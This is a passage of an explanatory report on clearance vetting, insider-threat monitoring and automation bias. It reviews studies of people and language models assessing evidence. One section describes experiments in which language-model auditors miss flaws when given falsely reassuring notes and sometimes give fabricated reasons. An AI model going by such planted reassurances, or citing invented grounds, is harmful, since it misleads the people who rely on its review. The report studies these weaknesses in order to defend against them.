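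Jack Teixeira's case is closer to what workplace monitoring is meant to catch. Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard and held a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents in online chat groups until the FBI arrested him in April 2023. The Pentagon had finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting by October 2021, but continuous vetting checks records such as arrests, debts and travel, and reading intelligence reports at work doesn't create any.

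But members of his unit knew of as many as four separate incidents, according to the Air Force inspector general's December 2023 report. They had seen him viewing intelligence he didn't need for his job. In September 2022, someone saw him writing on a sticky note after looking at classified material, and nobody verified what the note said or whether he had shredded it. The following month, he asked unusually detailed questions at a briefing.

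Supervisors told him to stop, but some of those who knew most deliberately kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had reported him properly, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier.

Better software might have helped, since the inspector general found that the unit had no controls to monitor what people printed. But the unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to help them understand the mission, so some of Teixeira's interest could have looked normal both to a colleague and to a program trained on the unit's habits. The people who had spoken to him had the best evidence, but a risk score can include what they know only if they report it, which is one reason to combine monitoring with interviews.

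### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose 10 people in an organisation of 100,000 are threats, and a tool flags 90 percent of threats and only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 threats and about 1,000 other people. This accuracy is far better than anyone has shown to be possible for detecting spies.

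A reviewer then examines all 1,009 cases by hand. Suppose the reviewer keeps 80 percent of the real cases under suspicion and dismisses 95 percent of the false ones.

| Stage | Real threats | Other staff | Total | Share who are real threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the tool | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| Still under suspicion after manual review | 7 | 50 | 57 | about 13% |

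The review clears about 950 innocent people and raises the chance that a remaining suspect is a real threat from less than one in a hundred to about one in eight. But an organisation that dismissed all 57 remaining suspects would still dismiss 50 innocent people.

The review also introduces errors, because the reviewer wrongly clears about two of the nine real threats that the tool flagged. The reviewer never sees the tenth, because the tool didn't flag it. Doubling the time spent on each flagged case might catch one or both of the two, but it can't catch the tenth. Finding that person requires checking unflagged cases or getting information from a source that doesn't depend on the tool.

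The share of flagged people who are real threats follows from a short formula. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of all staff who are real threats. Let *d* be the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate:

share of flags that are real = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, *f* matters much more than *d*. Perfect detection would raise the number of real threats flagged from 9 to 10, but 1,000 innocent people would still be flagged too. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would reduce that 1,000 to about 100. At Lang's rate for convicted spies, the same organisation would have one spy and about 1,000 false alarms.

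Continuous monitoring makes this harder because it repeats the test. If the tool has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging someone each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11 percent. In this organisation, that would be more than 11,000 people. In practice, many of the alarms would probably come from the same people, such as those who work odd hours or change projects often. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but they would come under suspicion repeatedly.

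The classic version of this argument is in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The report examined the use of lie detector tests to screen staff at the nuclear weapons laboratories. It used a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90. On this index, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.90 was a generous assumption for screening. The examiner can choose how suspicious a reading has to be before someone fails, so the report calculated the results at two settings.

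| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Avoid most false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the first setting, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy. With the second, only 41 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass and may be trusted more than before. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a more accurate test can reduce both. The committee concluded that polygraph tests were not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen employees.

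Defenders of the polygraph reply that the test may deter spies and that people sometimes confess during it. The committee accepted that both effects were possible. But both effects depend on people believing that the test works, and neither makes a passed test better evidence of loyalty. A similar defence applies to workplace monitoring, because staff who know that the company logs every download may steal less, even if the score rarely identifies a thief.

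The base-rate argument is much weaker for most continuous vetting alerts. An alert about a drunk-driving arrest reports an event that the adjudicative guidelines already treat as relevant, rather than predicting that someone will become a spy, and such events are common enough for an agency to check how often its alerts are accurate. Ninety-eight percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to NISPPAC, so most people with something on their record keep their access, and an alert about a real debt can be useful even when the right response is to do nothing. Agencies go wrong when they treat a record with no alerts as evidence that a person is no threat. Alexis's arrests could have triggered alerts, but nothing in Teixeira's arrest, credit or travel records would have distinguished him from millions of other people with clearances.

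## Language models as assessors of people

Fixed rules and record checks cannot weigh an applicant's explanation of a debt, but a language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to read and write prose) can at least process it. This ability appeals to agencies short of adjudicators and analysts, but it also brings software into the part of a case that has depended most on human judgement.

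### What agencies use and what they only plan

In February 2026, Overbaugh told Congress about automation by business rules and did not mention AI. By June, DCSA was openly promoting AI. Nehmer, the official who wants AI to make "little tiny decisions" and bring a human the evidence, said it could cut parts of vetting from "months to hours". He spoke of what the agency could do and was trying to do, which suggests that his proposal is still a plan, although according to the Defense One headline, AI was already making these cuts.

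In its strategic plan from the same month, DCSA aims to have at least 10 AI pilots in production by March 2027, but it doesn't say how many will involve vetting. The pilots must deliver "measurable cost or cycle-time reductions". DCSA also promises to prove the quality of its faster vetting, but the four targets under that promise cover adjudicators' productivity, speed, virtual interviews and a single record for each person. A tool that made adjudicators faster but slightly less accurate could therefore meet all four targets.

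DCSA's insider-threat centre is building a system that will combine the agency's data for analysts. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the centre's director, James Shappell, told a webinar that it was matching the data to two existing assessment tools: WAVR-21, for workplace violence, and TRAP-18, for terrorist radicalisation. Both give a trained assessor a list of warning signs to consider. Shappell wants AI to sort the signals and bring in a human analyst sooner. The research behind the two tools is an advantage, but it doesn't show that software can find the same warning signs in a database, and neither tool is designed to detect spies or thieves.

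DCSA's polygraph research is harder to classify. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that declassified slides and earlier Pentagon statements described AI tools for estimating trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. When asked about criticism of the idea, DCSA said its current research used no language models, other generative AI, facial analysis or vocal analysis. The agency did not address other kinds of AI that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to detect "deceptive speech".

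The use of AI has gone further in screening researchers who receive government money. Graham (2026) reports in *Meet the agency using AI to screen grant applicants* that the Transportation Department already uses it to look for applicants' links to foreign adversaries. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the Pentagon announced computer screening of the academics it funds after a watchdog found that two staff members could not adequately vet 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools should support the human analysts who "assess context and intent".

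Industry groups give similar advice. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a group of contractors and officials, proposed using AI to look for signs of disengagement in employees' messages and to distinguish angry employees from manipulated ones. INSA's *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) advises organisations to treat the output as decision support but offers no test results. It also states that governments use AI to detect espionage by combining behaviour patterns with "psychological profiling". The footnote for this claim mentions only DCSA's automated monitoring, and its link contains a ChatGPT tracking tag, which suggests the link came from a chatbot.

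*Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) considers software for nuclear sites that scores risk from documents and finds issues in background records. It concludes that human oversight is essential, partly because there are too few known insider cases to test such systems properly. Developers have to use substitute measures that may not predict how a system performs in practice.

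### From a case file to a recommendation

Suppose an agency used a language model on the engineer's file. The software would retrieve her documents, extract facts from them, write a summary, score the concerns and recommend an outcome. An error at any step would carry over into the later ones.

Neither Nehmer nor Shappell gave error rates for any of these steps. Error rates are easier to measure in software auditing, because researchers can test a model on a program with a known security flaw and on the same program with the flaw repaired. Nobody has a comparable set of known answers for trustworthiness. Liu and Gao (2026) ran a large set of such software tests in *Trusting the Tool*. Their results can't show how often a model would misjudge an applicant, but they show several ways models mishandle evidence.

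The software might retrieve a stranger's court record, or fail to retrieve the letter in which the engineer's lender agreed to a repayment plan. A model may not detect that a document is wrong. Liu and Gao cite an earlier benchmark in which models replaced correct answers with incorrect retrieved material more than 60 percent of the time. This happened less often when the error was implausible, but an arrest record for someone with the engineer's name in a city where she once lived would look plausible.

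Models seem better at extracting explicit facts. In a preliminary experiment on short programs, a DeepSeek model made 337 claims about the code's structure, and none was wrong. It made a few mistakes about values, such as how many times a loop ran. But interview notes are much less precise than code, and a model can copy a sentence correctly while missing what it means in context.

Omissions were a bigger problem. When the same model audited code for flaws, most of its errors were omissions or poor judgements. In a later test, the researchers removed accurate notes about the code's safety checks, and the model found 10 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. Reassuring details can therefore help a reader find a problem. A summary that left out the engineer's repayment plan would be unfair to her, and it would also give the adjudicator no reason to ask whether she had kept up the payments.

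A model may also invent facts to support a correct conclusion. Liu and Gao cite research in which models correctly identified flawed code but often gave fabricated or unverifiable reasons. If an adjudicator copied such reasons into a letter refusing a clearance, the applicant would have to answer an allegation with no basis in the file.

Scores can depend heavily on a model's settings. Without notes, one DeepSeek model flagged 36 percent of the functions (short, self-contained pieces of code) in the main test set. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it flagged 69 percent. It found 78 percent of the flawed functions instead of 45 percent, but correctly cleared only 36 percent of the repaired ones. A software update could change how many applicants an agency flags, even if the agency's policy stayed the same.

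The wording of a prompt can also affect a model's judgment. In a small test on 30 pairs of functions, the model judged both versions correctly in 11 pairs when it received a list of facts about the code. When it received the same facts as a checklist to work through, it got only five or six pairs right, because it tended to declare the code safe once it had finished the list. The sample is too small for a reliable estimate, but an agency that asked a model to work through the 13 adjudicative guidelines would have reason to test for the same effect.

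Bias is a particular concern when models assess people. INSA warns that AI may reinforce existing biases but doesn't measure the effect. There is some indirect evidence from software. Liu and Gao report that all eight models in one study were susceptible to added information about a program's author, the purpose of the task or an earlier verdict, none of which has any bearing on whether the code is safe. The study did not test for bias by ethnicity or dialect.

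Academics with Chinese colleagues have practical reason to worry about this kind of bias. Under the Pentagon's rules, a researcher can't lose funding just for writing a paper with a scientist in China, and officials must look at the researcher's funding and affiliations. Some academics told Sternstein they feared a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges. An agency could test a model for bias by changing only the name in a file, or rewriting an interview in another dialect, and checking whether the score changed.

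### The recruits who were not officers

A government hiring tool has already made a serious context error. In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used AI to sort recruits' CVs while trying to hire 10,000 officers. Recruits with law enforcement experience took four weeks of online training. Everyone else was supposed to attend an eight-week course at the agency's academy, which covered immigration law and gun handling and included fitness tests.

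Two law enforcement officials told NBC News that the tool treated anyone with the word "officer" on their CV as experienced, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026) reported that many recruits went to field offices without proper training as a result. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed a "technological snag" affecting about 200 hires, who then went to the academy for the full course, but denied that anyone had begun enforcement duties without appropriate training. The officials also said that field offices give new officers further training before sending them out.

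ICE identified the error in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring drive. As part of the remedy, staff manually reviewed the CVs of new hires. NBC News did not report how ICE found the error, which may or may not have been through manual review.

The error may have been hard to notice from the overall figures, because the tool classified most applicants as experienced and, according to the department, the vast majority of the new officers were. Reading a sample of CVs would have revealed the problem quickly, because anyone who saw "compliance officer" would know it wasn't a police job.

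The officials did not say what kind of AI the tool used, and a simple keyword search could make the same mistake. A good language model would probably do better with "compliance officer". But whatever the technology, the tool's favourable result let people skip a safeguard, so nobody had an immediate reason to check it.

### A vendor's test of insider-risk scores

Companies that sell monitoring software claim that AI can greatly reduce false alarms. In *AI-Driven IRM*, Koli, Kalra and colleagues (2025) tested a product made by their employer, the security company Vectoredge. They compared it with the company's own rule-based score, which adds points for things such as working outside office hours or using an unknown internet address.

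The rules are a weak baseline. They multiply a highly privileged administrator's risk score by between 0.5 and 0.9 and a low-privilege user's by 1.1, so the same behaviour gets a lower score when it comes from someone who could do more damage.

The new score comes from an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records of activity and reconstruct them. The score goes up when the autoencoder reconstructs a record badly, because the activity is probably unusual. Analysts can correct the score, and the system periodically retrains on their corrections. A DeepSeek language model then writes advice for the security team, but it doesn't produce the score.

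| | Rule-based score | AI score after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| **False positive rate** | 42% | 17% |
| **True positive rate** | 65% | 85% |
| **False negative rate** | 18% | 12% |

The claim of 59 percent fewer false positives is based on the fall from 42 to 17 percent. But the figures are inconsistent. A system either catches a real threat or misses it, so the true positive and false negative rates, as usually defined, should add up to 100 percent. They add up to 83 percent for the rules and 97 percent for the AI. Elsewhere, Koli and colleagues give the same starting rates of 42 and 18 percent for the AI model before it received any feedback, so it is unclear whether the improvement is over the old rules or over an untrained version of the new system.

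The test data are a bigger weakness. The researchers used the CERT dataset, Carnegie Mellon University's collection of simulated employee activity, along with data from the company's own systems. Security experts decided which activity was risky, and the researchers don't report any confirmed insiders among the real users. The model also learned from analysts' corrections, and experts and an administrator labelled the data used to evaluate it. Some of the improvement may mean only that the system learned to agree with its users.

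That could still save analysts time, since a tool that can predict what they usually dismiss will interrupt them less. But it is poor evidence that the tool would catch a careful thief. Even if the actual false alarm rate were 17 percent, it would be far above the 1 percent in the earlier worked example, where fewer than one flag in a hundred was a real threat. The study also didn't measure whether the language model's advice was correct.

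### Models that trust reassurance

An agency could try to catch such errors by having a language model check another system's results. The main experiment by Liu and Gao suggests that the model would be better at catching false alarms than misses.

The researchers gave models functions to audit, together with notes from a separate program that analyses code. Some notes were true. Others were falsely reassuring about a flawed function, for example by listing a safety check on a line that had none. A third group were false alarms that a repaired function lacked a check it actually had. The model could disprove either kind of false note by reading the code. Across all tests, the researchers ran 16,572 audits with 11 model configurations.

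One DeepSeek model caught 75 percent of the flawed functions when the notes were true, but only 64 percent when they were falsely reassuring. Of seven models tested later, four showed statistically significant drops of 13 to 19 percentage points.

False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any model, and sometimes improved it. The same DeepSeek model correctly cleared 79 percent of repaired functions when given a false alarm, up from 67 percent with true notes, because it looked for the check reported missing and found it. It disputed 80 percent of false alarms but only 28 percent of false reassurances.

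The model could have caught most of the false reassurances. When Liu and Gao asked it only to check individual claims, it disproved 76 percent of the false reassurances and 79 percent of the false alarms. When it missed false reassurances during an audit, it was usually because it didn't check them. Liu and Gao suggest that a model searches for the problem an alarm describes but moves on after a reassurance, though their experiment doesn't prove this.

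Telling the model to be careful did not reliably improve accuracy. Rewording reassurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points in the first test, but the gain on new functions was much smaller and could have been chance. A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model compared each note with the code, then passed any contradictions to the auditing call. On new functions with false reassurance, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54 to 66 percent. A model from Alibaba improved by only six points, which could also have been chance.

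If a vetting agency asked a language model to review an automatic approval, the model might accept a reassuring result such as "credit check: no issues" without examining the credit report. The review would then be worst at catching problems that the automated check had missed. The agency could reduce this risk by adding a separate step that compares every such result with the underlying document and shows the model any contradictions.

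This remedy has an important limit because a personnel file may lack the evidence needed to correct an assessment, whereas the code in the experiment contained everything needed to disprove a false note. Comparing a clean result with a clean credit report would never reveal a debt to an illegal bookmaker. False alarms, which appeared harmless in the experiment, may also cause harm when the subject is a person. A model can find a safety check in code, but the engineer's file might contain nothing to show that an arrest record belongs to someone else.

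Half the functions in the experiment had flaws, whereas nearly all clearance cases end favourably, and a model that treats approval as the norm might be even more likely to accept reassurance. All the models tested came from Chinese companies, and most ran with reasoning switched off, so the leading American models could behave differently. An agency could test its own model by planting false "no record" results in old files whose documents show otherwise, and counting how often the model flags the contradiction.

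## How a machine's verdict changes the reviewer's judgement

People can also accept a reassuring result without checking it. An agency that has a person review the software's results relies on that person to disagree when the software is wrong. Researchers have tested this, mostly with students, pilots, doctors and members of the public, by giving them faulty advice and counting how often they follow it.

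Suppose software has assessed the engineer's file and put a verdict at the top. The verdict might be "clean", although a bank statement in the file shows regular payments to a betting site, or "high risk", because the software attached a stranger's arrest record that lists a different date of birth. In either case, an adjudicator who read the whole file could find the mistake.

### Why reviewers defer

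Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran some of the first experiments on automation bias with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported her explanations for this bias. People prefer whatever takes the least thought, and many regard computers as authorities that know more than they do. They also feel less responsible for a job they share, even with a computer.

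Other researchers point to anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their own answer towards it. People also become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

| Cause | The file is marked "clean" | The file is marked "high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| **Saved effort** | The adjudicator skims the file and never reaches the bank statement. | Accepting the arrest record takes less work than tracing whose it is. |
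| **Anchoring** | The adjudicator sees the payments but moves only slightly from "no concern". | The adjudicator hears the engineer's denial but still thinks she is fairly risky. |
| **Belief in the machine's superiority** | The adjudicator assumes the software understood the payments better than a person would. | The adjudicator assumes the software matched the record correctly. |
| **Divided attention** | With other cases waiting, the clean file gets the least time. | The adjudicator reads about the arrest but overlooks the date of birth. |
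| **Diffused responsibility** | The adjudicator feels that the software has already cleared her. | The adjudicator expects someone to correct any mistake on appeal. |

Reviewers can sometimes save effort by rejecting the machine's verdict. The government has to give written reasons for a refusal, so a busy adjudicator may find it easier to explain away a flag than to act on it.

An agency will find it hard to tell from the outcome of a case which of these causes was involved. An adjudicator who approves the engineer despite the betting payments may have skipped the bank statement, noticed the payments and assumed the software had allowed for them, or looked at the page without taking it in, but the agency sees only an approval. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI law, describes the science on causes and remedies as uncertain. It also points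 out that nobody knows how to prove that a machine did not influence a human decision.

### Students and pilots with an unreliable assistant

In the founding experiment, described in *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid, usually right, that announced each event and told them what to do. Skitka's team told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were completely accurate.

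Over eight flights there were 100 events. The aid stayed silent about six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent, though another passage in the report implies 35 percent. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six events, or 3 percent. The comparison shows that the aid caused most of these omission errors.

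Commission errors were more common. Students followed the aid's wrong instructions 65 percent of the time, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Students without the aid received no instructions, so there is no equivalent figure for them.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. An agency that measured only overall accuracy would have judged the aid a success and might not have noticed the new errors.

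Laziness and blind trust don't fully explain the results. Students with the aid said they had tried as hard as those without it. They also underestimated its reliability, estimating that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. But students who said the aid had let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who thought it had made them more accurate. Students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have been explaining their mistakes in hindsight.

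Adding a second person might not help if diffused responsibility is part of the problem. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. The researchers told both members of each pair to monitor the instruments, and also gave one of them, the co-pilot, arithmetic to do. The pairs made as many commission errors and as many omission errors as the students working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors, but nothing Skitka tried reduced omission errors.

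Professional pilots can make similar mistakes. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with electronic displays fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed. In one such test, described by Aviation Today, a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire on a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough evidence to do so.

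An adjudicator might likewise act on a name match despite knowing that it doesn't prove an arrest. But a pilot who suspects a fire has very little time, and shutting down a healthy engine may seem safer than letting a fire burn. Adjudicators have longer to think and can ask for more evidence.

### Doctors with wrong advice

Medical experiments are closer to adjudication because doctors also interpret ambiguous evidence. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious each of 40 scans looked. The researchers deliberately gave a wrong AI suggestion for 12 of them. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell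 from 80 to 20 percent.

The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. Seeing somebody else's answer may therefore explain more of the drop in accuracy than believing that the machine is superior.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) measured how often experts abandoned a correct judgement. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a real AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was accurate on about half the images. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

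The experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help. In 38 of them, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side of the threshold. In another 29, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. The AI thus caused more errors at the threshold than it fixed, even though it made the experts' estimates more accurate on average.

The 7 percent is a share of all the aided estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't directly comparable to the much larger drop in the mammography experiment. Some of the 38 changes might also have happened without the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and no group in the study repeated the task unaided to show how much people's own estimates vary over two weeks.

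Half the estimates had a ten-second countdown. Time pressure didn't change how often experts abandoned a correct answer, which happened 19 times in 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 times without it. But these mistakes were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With so few cases, the difference is only suggestive.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring. A common measure is the weight of advice:

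weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a pathologist first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 40 percent, the weight given to the AI's advice is (40 − 20) / (60 − 20), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they accepted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, which gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate a weight of 0.55. Under time pressure, the weights were almost equal.

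Giving an independent adviser of similar skill about half the weight is sensible. But the experts also moved their estimates towards poor advice, though less strongly. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of AI risks, concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and varies with the task. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Similarly, if an agency lets adjudicators accept a verdict with one click but requires them to write a page to reject it, more wrong verdicts are likely to stand.

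### Evidence from national security

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was right.

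Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how much they had used it. Using a statistical model, Horowitz and Kahn estimated the rate at 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. They argue that beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people with more knowledge learn when to question it.

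These rates include changes that followed good advice, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 participants correctly answered both of the study's factual questions about AI. If the pattern holds for adjudicators, those who have used AI a little might defer to it more than those who have never used it. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and didn't test whether learning about AI changes anyone's behaviour.

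*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, directly measured how often people switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age who had taken the same test in the earlier survey. It counted only the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the comparison group in 9.0 percent.

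The advice was right in roughly half of those trials. After adjustment for other differences, the rates in the trials with wrong advice were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group. People's background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, although the statistical model would not have detected a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study.

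Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results. Cadets were almost twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, and whether the adviser was human made little difference. An agency would want its reviewers to behave this way. But the study didn't test the training, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

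None of these experiments tested clearance adjudicators. The cadets, who were preparing for national-security careers, sorted pictures of aircraft in a few seconds. The pathology experts were making professional judgements, but each image had a known answer. An adjudicator may spend hours on a file and never learn whether the decision was right. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained people, but an agency can't use them to estimate how often it would mislead an adjudicator. Neither aircraft study measured omission errors, which are the main danger when the software has marked a file as clean.

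### When reviewers resist the machine

Experts doing their own jobs may be less prone to automation bias than most experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Several of the nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to care about tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts worked on tasks that matched their jobs, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent.

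This is encouraging for adjudicators, who are trained for their work and answer for their decisions. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts doing a familiar task, and wrong suggestions still misled them badly. Ziadeh and Knoche also note that most of the studies that found bias asked people to make predictions from incomplete information, as adjudicators do. People relied on AI more when the evidence conflicted than when the answer was obvious. An adjudicator might want the software's help most in a case like the engineer's, where a gambling debt has to be weighed against years of good work.

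Experts can also be too attached to their own first opinion. In the pathology experiment, they were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their earlier estimates, whether or not the AI was right. A reviewer who accepts advice only when it fits an existing belief becomes more confident but no more accurate. An adjudicator who was already suspicious of applicants with foreign relatives might accept a "high risk" rating without question but double-check a "clean" one. The software would then appear to confirm the adjudicator's prejudice. The experiment didn't test prejudice, so this is only a plausible extension of its findings.

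Some people reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people trust a system less once it has failed, even if it is usually very reliable. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites an experiment in which people judged machine advisers more harshly than human advisers with the same error rate.

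Kahn and colleagues report a much more dramatic result. By their count, both cadets and the comparison group rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably too high. The researchers say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, which should be about half of the easier trials with AI advice. But 236 cadets doing five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 easier trials with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included trials in which people already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

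Even if algorithm aversion is less common than that, it could affect flags and clean results differently. Adjudicators find out that the software was wrong when they investigate a false alarm, but usually not when it misses a problem. In PERSEREC's tests, adjudicators approved nearly every Secret file that the rules had referred to them. Someone who reviewed such files every day could reasonably conclude that flags rarely matter, but would have no similar reason to doubt clean results. Distrust of flags and trust in clean results would both lead to more approvals.

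### Why rare problems are easy to overlook

Reviewers also have less reason to stay alert when problems are rare. Suppose 2 percent of files hold a disqualifying problem, roughly the share of clearance cases that don't end favourably. Software flags 90 percent of those files and 10 percent of the others. The share of files marked "clean" that still hold a problem is:

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 0.23 percent

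That is about one file in 440. An adjudicator who read ten files marked clean a day would come across one with a problem about every two months. If the software improved and caught 99 percent of problems, the figure would be about one in 4,400, and the wait would be almost two years.

Each uneventful file makes the next one seem more likely to be fine. Careful reading takes time every day and rarely turns up anything, so even a conscientious reviewer may start to skim. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) caution that the word "over-reliance" can obscure the different reasons people miss problems when an alerting system gives no alert, and that more training won't fix all of them. Reading a file less closely when good software has flagged nothing is partly sensible, since a clean result does make a problem less likely.

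Better software can make its remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

Errors are far more common in most experiments than they would be in a set of mostly clean personnel files. Skitka's aid failed to announce six events in 100, the mammography researchers planted wrong advice on 30 percent of scans, and the advice in the aircraft tests was wrong about half the time. Adjudicators might miss a larger share of problems than the people in these studies did, because they would have much less reason to expect one. Measuring this directly would be expensive. If one file in 440 had a problem, each participant would have to read hundreds of clean files for a single chance to miss something.

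## Making manual review catch the machine's errors

An agency might ask why it should pay for reviewers who defer to software and skim the files it marks clean. In research on prediction, people are also often less accurate than a simple formula, so a reviewer who overrules good software may add errors instead of removing them.

### When a formula does better than a person

Psychologists call it clinical prediction when a person weighs the facts in their head, and mechanical prediction when a formula combines them. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies comparing the two and found that the formula almost always did as well as the person or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 percent more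 accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. The formula did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of those studies, depending on the analysis.

Hiring is closer to vetting, and a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, whose abstract appears on the blog Decision Science News, found that combining applicants' data by formula instead of by human judgement improved predictions of job performance by more than 50 percent. Human judgement did worse even when the judges were experts who knew the job and the organisation. People are good at gathering information about an applicant but much worse at combining it into one verdict.

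Judges have the same difficulty. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict which defendants would miss their court date or commit a crime if released before trial. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. The researchers estimated from simulations that following the model could have cut such failures by up to 24.7 percent, or the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent. Even a model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, probably because it left out their inconsistencies.

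Gains like these have not appeared in real courts. In the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations 70 percent of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without the tool. Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then returned to their old habits, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But judges can be right to ignore the score. One analysis of the randomised trial found that the tool, used alone, would have made more errors than the judges and been needlessly harsh.

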